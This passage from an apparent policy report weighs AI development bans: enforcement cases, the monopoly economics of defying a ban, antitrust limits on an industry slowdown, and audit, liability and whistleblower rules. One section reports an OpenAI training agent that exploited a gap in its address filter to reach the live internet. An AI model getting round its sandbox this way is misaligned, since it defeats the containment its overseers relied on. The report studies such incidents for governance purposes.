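| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

The figure of zero is almost certainly wrong. Miners can hide their location by routing their traffic through another country, and the Cambridge researchers thought that many had done this and kept working in secret. By September, some had probably become less careful about hiding, so the apparent return includes miners who never left.

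But the ban did shut down a lot of mining. The world's total mining power, which anyone can estimate from the bitcoin network itself, fell by about half between May and early July 2021. It recovered by the end of the year, partly because owners shipped their machines abroad. The US share rose from 17% in April to 35% in August.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that Bitcoin mining in China was growing again, helped by cheap surplus electricity in regions such as Xinjiang. It cited an estimate from Hashrate Index, a mining data service, that China had about 14% of the world's mining power in October. China's share was 46% in April 2021, before the ban, but the world total had since grown more than sixfold, so the smaller share represented roughly twice as many calculations per second. China's electricity use for mining probably grew much less, because newer machines use less electricity per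 calculation.

The Chinese case is a warning about long bans, but bitcoin mining is easier to hide than frontier AI training. A mining machine can work almost alone and needs only a slow internet connection, so someone who splits 10,000 machines among 100 warehouses loses little income. 10,000 AI chips training one model are harder to spread out because they must constantly exchange large amounts of data. But the total amount of mining is easier to monitor, because the bitcoin network reveals how much is happening worldwide, though not where. No similar public count exists for AI training.

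### OpenAI's autumn pause

None of these governments stopped a company from training an AI model. OpenAI did that itself in September 2026.

An experimental OpenAI agent was practising web searches during training on 20 September and was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up, and reached a public chatbot that way. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools. OpenAI had argued that its training was safe partly because the models could not reach the live internet, but the incident showed that they could.

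OpenAI would restart training only after confirming that it had closed the gap and having its testers make further attempts to break the system. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with training environments cut off from the internet, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). On 23 October the company said that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, as reported in Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

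A regulator could impose the same kind of pause, requiring the company to repair a specific fault and pass a test. It would need its own testers to judge whether the company had passed. It would also need to learn about the fault, and in this case the information came from OpenAI. A company that expected a long government shutdown after every report might be less willing to disclose such incidents.

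### Why the short orders worked

| Case | Who had to obey | How officials could check | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | One company | Try to use the service | 18 days | Full shutdown within hours |
| GPT-5.6 | One company | Try to use the service, review the list of partners | 12 days | Limited release |
| ChatGPT in Italy | One company | Try to use the service | About four weeks | National block within about a day |
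| Bitcoin mining in China | Thousands of miners | Look for heavy electricity use | More than five years so far | Large fall, then partial return |

In each of the three AI cases, officials dealt with one company, knew where to find it, and could have spotted disobedience by opening the product. Each company also had a lot to lose. A person who deliberately breaks American export law can get up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders–Casar bill. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and Bove points out that open hostility with the government could have interfered with the sale. It is impossible to say how much each of these factors mattered, or whether Anthropic would have obeyed a government with less power over it.

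The orders also worked because the companies still controlled their models. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the letter of 12 June would have arrived too late. Once weights are published, export controls can work only at certain points in the supply chain, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

The companies also gave up fairly little by obeying. Anthropic could keep selling its older models, and both it and OpenAI could expect to get their products back if they satisfied the officials. They could not expect that under a permanent development ban. A company that negotiated for 18 days might spend years in court if it stood to lose its next product for good. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain label in court when the export letter arrived.

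Some of the conditions that helped in June would also apply to a development ban, since the leading American developers are well known and within reach of the courts. But officials would need chip records and inspectors to detect secret training, which they cannot check for by opening an app. The June case is therefore better evidence that a government could halt a known training run for a few weeks, with clear conditions for restarting, than that it could keep a whole industry from training frontier models for years.

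## Whether an unevenly obeyed ban would create a monopoly

The sceptical argument assumes that a company that keeps training during a ban will end up owning the technology. A lone violator could earn far more than before, because its competitors would have stopped. But it would have to sell an illegal product without losing the product or its customers. A ban could also help large companies that obey it, which seems a more likely way for it to reduce competition. There are three routes from a ban to a concentrated market, meaning one in which a few companies make most of the sales:

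- One company defies the ban while its rivals stop.
- The law offers exemptions or charters that only large companies can get.
- Everyone stops, and the freeze preserves the lead of the companies that were ahead.

### The profit from being the only seller

To study competition between a few companies, economists often use a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In its simplest form, all the companies sell the same product at the same cost. Each decides how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. The price falls as their total sales rise.

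Suppose five companies sell subscriptions to an advanced chatbot, and each subscription costs $10 a month to serve. If the companies sell *Q* million subscriptions in total, the monthly price is 70 − *Q* dollars. In equilibrium each company sells 10 million, so the price is $20 and each company makes a profit of $100 million a month.

No company can increase its profit by changing only its own sales. If the other four sell 40 million in total and the fifth sells *q* million, the price is 30 − *q* dollars and the fifth company's profit is (20 − *q*) × *q* million dollars. That is $100 million when *q* is 10 and $99 million when *q* is 9 or 11.

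In general, if the price is *a* − *bQ*, each unit costs *c* and there are *n* equal companies, each one earns

*(a − c)² ÷ (b × (n + 1)²)*

The table applies this formula to the example.

| Companies | Subscriptions per company | Price | Monthly profit per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 million | $20 | $100 million |
| 4 | 12 million | $22 | $144 million |
| 3 | 15 million | $25 | $225 million |
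| 2 | 20 million | $30 | $400 million |
| 1 | 30 million | $40 | $900 million |

A company that stays while its four rivals leave therefore earns nine times as much. Its customers pay twice the old price, and 20 million people give up their subscriptions.

The reward for breaking the ban rises as other companies obey it, so a government should expect the last of five companies to be the hardest to persuade. That company gains $100 million a month by breaking the ban if its four rivals also break it, and $900 million a month if they all obey. If the chance of punishment is the same in both cases, the fine needed to deter it is nine times as large when the others obey.

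But the same arithmetic weakens the claim that large companies in general would ignore a ban and take over the market. A second violator cuts the first one's profit from $900 million to $400 million. If all five large companies kept developing AI and only small ones stopped, the market would look much as it did before the ban.

### What a lawbreaker could sell

The model assumes that the violator can sell freely for as long as it likes. But a government that finds the forbidden AI system can seize it and end the monopoly, so the violator's earnings depend heavily on how quickly the ban is enforced. In the example, a company that loses its system after three months earns $2.7 billion from it, while one that keeps it for five years earns $54 billion.

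Many customers might also refuse to buy, since a bank or a hospital would be reckless to rely on a model that the police could switch off. If half of all customers at every price refused, the violator's profit would fall to $450 million a month, which is still more than four times what it earned before. Far more customers would have to refuse before the company lost its incentive to break the ban.

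Rivals that obey a ban on developing stronger models would stay in the market, because they could keep selling the models they have. If an older model costs $20 a month and a customer thinks the illegal one is worth $5 more, the violator can charge that customer at most $25, not $40. Foreign companies would also limit the price. Just one with an equally good model would reduce the violator's profit to the $400 million in the table.

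A company could avoid some of these problems by training a model in secret and keeping it for its own staff. It could use the model to write software or design its next system, and it would have a head start if the ban ended. This is the most plausible way for a violator to gain a lasting advantage, but the company would have to hide thousands of chips and give up the subscription income that makes the monopoly in the table so profitable.

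### Permits that large companies can get more easily

A company can profit from a ban without breaking it if the government grants exceptions. Anang Mittal, a former aide to Republican leaders in Congress, draws on the history of India to make this argument in *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*. He reasons that a pause would require officials to define the banned work, measure dangerous abilities and decide who deserves an exception, which amounts to a permit system. Officials would depend on the largest companies for technical advice, so those companies would help write the definitions. They could also afford to comply more easily than a start-up.

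Mittal compares an unevenly obeyed ban to the License Raj, the system of permits and quotas that India adopted after independence. The system was supposed to direct scarce capital and keep the rich from dominating a poor country. By Mittal's account, big businesses hired lawyers and made friends in government, while rules meant to protect small producers kept them too small to become serious employers or exporters.

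The comparison with Indian licences fits some parts of a ban better than others. Nobody could get a permit to build superintelligence under the Sanders–Casar bill, so that prohibition would favour no one. The charters the bill would require after its pause are much closer to Indian licences. India's system covered ordinary goods across much of the economy, whereas a compute limit would affect only companies that train very large models. Mittal's alternative, guardrails for the largest frontier models, would also need definitions, and officials would probably ask the same companies for advice.

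The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, uses the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain how such rules can win support. When American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays, Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close. The institute casts AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. The campaigners can be sincere, and the developers may share their concerns, but the resulting rules can still raise smaller rivals' costs. Large developers know more about the technology than legislators do and already have lobbyists, while the founders of future companies have nobody to represent them.

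R Street thinks strong competition gives the leading companies a motive to seek such rules. It reports that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. These figures show what the leaders could gain from protection, but not that they have obtained it.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, worries more about power than prices. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that people inside a licensed company could use and alter the full model, while everyone else could use it only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The insiders could use the full model to build the next one faster, so their lead would grow. A licensing board would decide who could join them, making it a tempting target for regulatory capture.

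Even without a licensing law, Anthropic already gives selected partners a version of its model with fewer safeguards than the public gets, and its own staff have even fuller access. A licensing law could make this gap harder for newcomers to close. A ban that also stopped the leading companies from building stronger models would instead keep their staff from gaining a further advantage, as long as the companies obeyed it.

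Experts on AI policy are more worried about capture that weakens rules than about capture that makes them too strict. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and similar organisations, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They counted an outcome as capture only if industry influence had produced a policy against the public interest, so a company that persuades legislators to adopt a good rule has not captured them.

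Most of the experts did not think that the industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about its influence. They most often mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems legislators discuss. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. One European expert described attempts to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

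The sample is small, and the interviews predate the 2026 ban bills. But OpenAI's later lobbying against California's SB 1047 fits what the experts feared. It also weakens the License Raj story as a prediction, because a company that expected strict rules to protect it would have had less reason to oppose them.

Legislators can spare small companies by setting the threshold high enough. A start-up that builds an accounting tool on an existing model will never come near a limit of 10²⁵ operations, so it would not need a charter. A threshold helps a small company less if it wants to catch up with the leaders, because the company reaches the limit just as it becomes a serious competitor. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* pointed out in 2023 that some challengers to the biggest companies were asking governments to intervene, so support for a safety rule does not prove regulatory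 capture.

### What data protection law did to competition

Economists have measured how competition changed after the EU introduced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a costly law that limits how companies collect and share personal data. The law took effect on 25 May 2018, applies to small companies as well as large ones, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

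Websites often send visitors' data to outside companies, called vendors, that place advertisements, host videos or count visits. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018. They visited each site repeatedly through a connection that appeared to be in France and used software to record the site's vendors.

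| | One week after the GDPR took effect | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | Down 15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | Up 17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | Down 24% | Down 6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | Up 25.3% | Up 6.3% |

Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors than smaller ones, and most of the increase in concentration came from Google and Facebook. Website owners may have thought that a famous vendor offered better service or was less likely to cause legal trouble. Customers of AI companies might favour the holder of a government charter for the same reasons.

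The recovery by the end of the year is hard to interpret. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020, so websites may have brought back small vendors because they had stopped worrying about the law. The number of vendors had also been growing for years, and the researchers had no clean comparison group of unaffected websites. They therefore relied mainly on the figures for the first week. They had no data on prices, so they could not tell whether the large vendors used their stronger position to charge more.

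*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares investment deals for young technology companies in the EU with those in the United States and elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. After the regulation took effect, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States, according to INFORMS (2021), the society that publishes the journal. The fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data, and 30.3% for those no more than three years old.

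These figures may overstate the loss, since a deal that moved from Berlin to Boston would lower the European count and raise the American one. The effect was largest in the first six months. A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors also became less likely to lead European deals or to fund them alone.

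Together, the studies are good evidence that a broad and expensive law can favour large companies and discourage new ones, at least for a while. Google and Facebook gained because customers trusted them to comply with the GDPR, so the studies do not support the claim that companies gain by ignoring a law. The measured effects are also far short of monopoly, and a compute threshold would exempt most of the small companies that the GDPR covered.

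### The leaders' position under a freeze

If every company obeyed a ban, the leaders would keep the models, customers and data centres they already had, and a newcomer could not overtake them by training a larger model. Suppose the best existing model took 10²⁶ operations to train, and the law now limits everyone to 10²⁵. A newcomer could not match that model until better methods cut the computing needed to train an equally good one by a factor of ten.

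At the rates Barnett cites for progress in training methods, this would take about seven months to two years. The leaders would probably improve their own models during that time, but they would face the same limit. A simple compute limit might therefore narrow the leaders' advantage instead of preserving it.

The result changes if the ban also restricts research. If progress slowed to a tenth of its former speed, the newcomer would need about 6 to 21 years to catch up. Restrictions on research would therefore protect the companies that were ahead when the ban began. Legislators could reduce this advantage by making the leaders withdraw models above the limit, though the public would then lose access to those models.

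Even if a permanent ban protected the leading companies, it would prevent them from selling the much stronger models that investors expected when they paid for data centres. The companies would have to compete with today's models while open-weight models, which already trail by only a few months, caught up. A leading company might still prefer a short pause that hurt its rivals more, but it has little to gain from a permanent ban that leaves every company selling nearly the same thing.

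Chip controls could create a different kind of concentration, in the ownership of data centres. The MIRI treaty would move all but small clusters into monitored data centres, so a university that now owns its chips might have to rent space from a large operator. Three companies already control roughly two thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). A government that required monitored data centres would have to prevent their owners from overcharging or excluding competitors.

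### Whether AI tends towards monopoly anyway

A ban should be compared with the market that would exist without it. The AI Now Institute argues in *Tackle Corporate Concentration Across the Entire AI Stack* that this market is already becoming more concentrated. It blames permissive regulation, and says that large technology companies use mergers, acquisitions and circular spending deals to gain power at every stage, from data and chips to finished products. If so, fear of monopoly is also a reason to regulate.

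Two legal scholars, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, go further and argue that AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry in which one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. In symbols, if *C* is the cost of producing a given quantity, then

*C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)*

for any way of dividing production between two companies. Railways are the usual example, because a second track between the same two towns costs a great deal and may carry few extra passengers. Training a frontier model is also expensive, while answering one more question is cheap. Popular models may attract more users, whose data can then make the models better still.

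Goldstein and Salib reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (*Minnesota Law Review*, 2026) that training costs are small compared with the market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train a model such as GPT-5, $5 billion to run it and more than $10 billion in revenue. A market of that size can support several companies that each pay for their own training.

Their other main argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $12.5 million two years later. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, whereas DeepSeek reported spending a little over $5 million on V3, a better model released in late 2024. Critics have noted that the DeepSeek figure leaves out earlier research, but other companies can now use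 what DeepSeek learned. Goldstein and Salib compare the leading AI company to a railway whose rivals see the cost of laying track halve every eight months.

They also doubt that user data gives the leaders a decisive advantage. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This requires well-designed problems more than millions of customers. People also have different tastes, so some will pay for Claude and others for ChatGPT even if one is better on average.

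Figures from Brookings are less reassuring. Closed models account for about 80% of use and 96% of revenue, although open models are often cheaper and nearly as good. Businesses that have built their software around one model may find it costly to switch, so cheaper competitors do not automatically win customers. But several companies share that 96%, which suggests a few firms dominate the market rather than one. Goldstein and Salib accept that about four companies lead the field, and think this may even be close to the best number for encouraging innovation.

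Their argument also depends on followers being free to train models. If one American company defied a ban and its domestic rivals obeyed, nobody in the United States could lawfully copy its progress six months later. Foreign developers not covered by the ban could, and their open-weight models would be the main limit on the violator's power. The violator's monopoly would therefore be stronger under a worldwide ban that every other developer obeyed than under a ban in only one country.

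AI companies could be powerful even if they compete with each other. Goldstein and Salib imagine that in 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion but keep only 1% as profit. All four are immensely powerful, though none is a monopolist.

### Companies that slow down together

If competition pushes companies to take risks, they could agree to slow down without waiting for a ban. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the Cournot example shows why. If the five companies agreed to sell 6 million subscriptions each instead of 10 million, the price would rise from $20 to $40 and each would earn $180 million a month instead of $100 million. An agreement to release better models more slowly could harm subscribers in a similar way, even if its purpose were safety.

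On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to coordinate a slowdown. He wrote that the government should help with such talks or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably. Sam Altman then said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and the company's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

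Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want a court order to stop the alleged agreement, and damages of three times their losses. Their complaint relies on press reports and public statements by executives, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. The subscribers treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk.

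According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers object only to a collective decision to slow down and accept that each company may do so on its own. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That pressure is why the companies wanted to act together, but acting together exposes them to the lawsuit even though it might make a slowdown work.

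The subscribers still have to prove that the companies made an agreement and that it harmed them. Executives who publicly support the same idea may not have promised one another anything. OpenAI's confirmation that it was working with its rivals is stronger evidence of contact, but the companies may have discussed safety tests without agreeing to delay a product. No court seems to have ruled on the matter by early December.

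Officials were suspicious of the companies' request for antitrust protection. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported in September that Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits. In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering conversations, but by October Law360 was describing a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which would be much easier to abuse.

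Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but wanted guidance from the authorities. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that officials could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers ban competitive bidding in the name of public safety.

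Existing antitrust law may allow more joint safety work than the companies fear. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have several legal ways to do it. For example, sharing a method for detecting jailbreaks carries far less antitrust risk than agreeing on a release date.

A development ban would avoid much of this problem. A company that Congress orders to stop training does not need an agreement with its rivals, and the subscribers say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation. A ban would also deal with the temptation to cheat on a private agreement. In the example, if a company's four partners kept to 6 million subscriptions each, it could sell 18 million and raise its monthly profit from $180 million to $324 million. The partners could hardly ask a court to enforce an illegal agreement, but a government could punish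 a company that broke a ban.

### A state monopoly

A ban might also leave a government, rather than a company, in control of the strongest AI if the law stopped private developers but exempted military or intelligence projects. The British draft would bind the government too, to prevent this. Mittal thinks China might exempt military research from an international pause, and other states could do the same.

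The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a monopoly on producing the material for nuclear weapons and reactors, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. A government that wanted similar control over AI could take over the largest data centres or hire one company to do the work.

Goldstein and Salib think a single company under state direction would be a disaster for innovation, because even the best researchers disagree about which methods will work and somebody has to try them all. They also doubt that a state-run developer could compete for scarce researchers against private companies with enormous budgets. A ban would solve the hiring problem, since private companies could no longer offer those researchers frontier work. Innovation would still be slower, but supporters of a ban might regard that as an advantage.

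The main danger of a state monopoly is that officials could use the models to watch political opponents or break into other countries' networks, and citizens could not turn to a competitor. An elected government can lose office, and courts and legislatures can restrain it in ways that do not apply to a private company. But these checks work badly when a programme is secret. Howard warned that people who want power would seek jobs in the government departments that control access to AI, as well as in the companies that build it.

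A government can gain some of this control without owning anything, as American officials did during the restricted launch of GPT-5.6.

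## What regulation short of a ban can do

A government can make AI companies publish safety plans, admit inspectors or pay for damage without banning their work or taking it over. Some companies would break these rules, but the rules can still be useful, just as speed limits slow most traffic even though drivers break them every day. Violations would be a reason to reject a rule only if people were worse off with a rule that some companies break than with no rule at all.

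### When partial obedience is worse than none

Suppose five AI companies each receive 20 serious attempts at misuse a year, 100 in total, and a rule requires each company to block three quarters of them. If three companies obey and the other two block none, 45 attempts are blocked and 55 go ahead. Some of the people blocked will try the other two companies. If 15 do, and succeed, 70 attempts go ahead. Even if all 45 switch and succeed, the total only returns to 100, so the rule wastes money but doesn't increase misuse.

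The total can rise above 100 only if the rule makes something else worse. It could hold careful companies back so much that careless ones take the lead, as Alexander feared a pause would. It could take good tools away from defenders. It could also give false reassurance, for example if a hospital trusted a model for passing an inspection that tested very little.

A weak rule can also replace a stronger one. In June 2026 members of Congress circulated the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would have set federal rules for frontier developers and overridden many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of the state laws it would remove. If that is right, the act could leave people worse off even if every company fully complied.

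The risk of a race is greatest when obeying a rule puts a company at a large disadvantage. A company may lose its business if it stops training, but it loses almost nothing to rivals by publishing a safety plan. The sceptical argument is therefore much weaker against undemanding rules than against a development ban, though such rules may also prevent less.

### Published plans and incident reports

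After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, state legislators focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and protecting their models' parameters from theft. They must also issue a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents, and send it summaries of the risks from models that only their own staff use.

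New York's RAISE Act is similar but requires faster incident reports. The European Union's AI Act places comparable duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both must still obey the Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
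| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

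No fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for these models seems to have been made public. Enforcement is difficult partly because companies write their own plans. When OpenAI was accused of breaking SB 53, the dispute was about the wording of its plan. A company can write a vague plan, or weaken a strict one as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Publication still helps, because breaking a promise in the plan then violates the law, and journalists and rivals can compare the promise with the product.

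These laws do little about everyday misuse. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If fraudsters used a chatbot to take $1,000 from each of a million pensioners, the losses would total $1 billion but come from a million separate incidents.

The reporting duty also has gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws, unlike the June federal draft, generally require actual harm before an event counts as a critical safety incident. If thieves copy a company's model, SB 53 does not require the company to report the theft as a critical incident until someone is hurt or killed. Officials therefore lose time they could have used to warn hospitals and banks.

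### Outside testers and resident inspectors

Outside testers can check whether a company's plan is any good and whether it follows the plan. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, shows how this could work. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sorts developers above 10²⁶ operations into three tiers:

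- All of them would publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the government about critical incidents.
- Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework and have an independent audit every year.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence, to assess them continuously.

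The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The developer hires its own verifier, which is an obvious weakness because a strict verifier may lose its client to a lenient one. The government could refuse to license the lenient one, and the bill would require a congressional watchdog to report each year on how independent the verifiers are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry.

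The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private verifiers on the grounds that adequate tests do not exist yet. Testers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. The piece argues that licensing would draw money and talent into a field that now depends on a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which must negotiate for access. This is a good reason to pay several groups to develop tests, but a weaker reason to let a company choose its own verifier.

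Some developers would accept inspectors voluntarily. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, found the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies promising but wanted a law covering every company. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. A later administration could drop that demand much more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

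A company might show testers one model while its staff use a stronger one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes checking the hardware as well. An auditor would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was doing, which would protect trade secrets.

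### Approval before release

An approval rule requires a company to satisfy officials before the public can use its model. American officials have exercised this kind of control informally since June 2026. Belfield describes how a formal system could develop, with companies first notifying the government of large training runs, then submitting risk assessments, and eventually needing permission to start. Regulators could also demand more tests or stronger safeguards before release. A company that refused to take part could lose the right to buy large numbers of advanced chips, which might worry it more than a fine.

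Such a system depends on having enough qualified officials. Suppose an agency can test 12 models a year and companies submit 20. If models can go on sale when the agency misses its deadline, eight a year reach the public without a full test. If models have to wait, the queue grows by eight a year, and companies will press for easier tests. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this problem about a proposed federal framework on OpenAI's website, which would let companies release a model if the government's evaluator ran out of time.

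Belfield expected a light workload because only a few companies could train frontier models, and each did so once or twice a year. That assumption already looks outdated, since Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, and OpenAI followed GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 within a few months. Officials could save time by testing only what had changed, but small changes to safeguards can matter a lot.

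Approval before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. It does much less about a model that never goes on sale, because the company's staff can still use it and thieves can still steal it. Belfield cites RAND's five-level security scale, on which no AI company had reached level three in 2024. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

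### Liability for harm

Liability lets people claim damages from a company whose product has harmed them. The threat of paying damages gives the company a reason to work out for itself which safeguards are adequate, so officials don't have to decide that in advance.

Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $1 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, so a company that had to pay for the whole disaster would buy it. But if victims could prove their case only one time in four, the safeguard would save the company just $2.5 million a year, and it would be cheaper to go without.

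A company's liability is especially hard to prove in cases of misuse. A fraudster may have deleted the conversation or used several models, and a court may hold the fraudster solely responsible for the crime. A victim who wins can collect no more than the company owns, and no payment can make up for a catastrophe with no survivors.

The EU is about to make some of these claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and injured people don't have to show that its maker was careless. They still have to show that the software was defective and caused their injury. In the United States, courts are applying older rules on negligence and defective products to AI, and Congress has not settled how far developers should be liable.

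American legislators have proposed both more and less liability for AI developers. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would apply more clearly to an AI agent that broke into a hospital's network on its own than to one that did so on a criminal's instructions. According to VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed information such as their training data and evaluation methods. A doctor could use that information to choose a safer tool, but an injured patient might lose a claim against the developer.

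### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees often know about a violation long before an inspector does. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and those employees can sue if they are punished anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell anyone who uses it what the company is doing in response.

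The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who sees a dangerous test result may not qualify, although California's general law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct. This leaves a gap for employees outside those jobs who report conduct that is dangerous but legal, which is common in an industry with few specific rules.

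Federal protection is less certain. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the June draft's provisions, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act left them out, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act.

A ban on retaliation may not be enough to persuade people to speak up. An employee at a leading laboratory may own shares worth millions of dollars and has few comparable employers to go to. A reward like those the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays to whistleblowers could make up for some of what the employee might lose. It might also encourage weak or exaggerated reports, so an agency would need staff who could check them.

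### Three proposals before Congress

In December 2026 Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which removes Bullock's main objection to the June draft.

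| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
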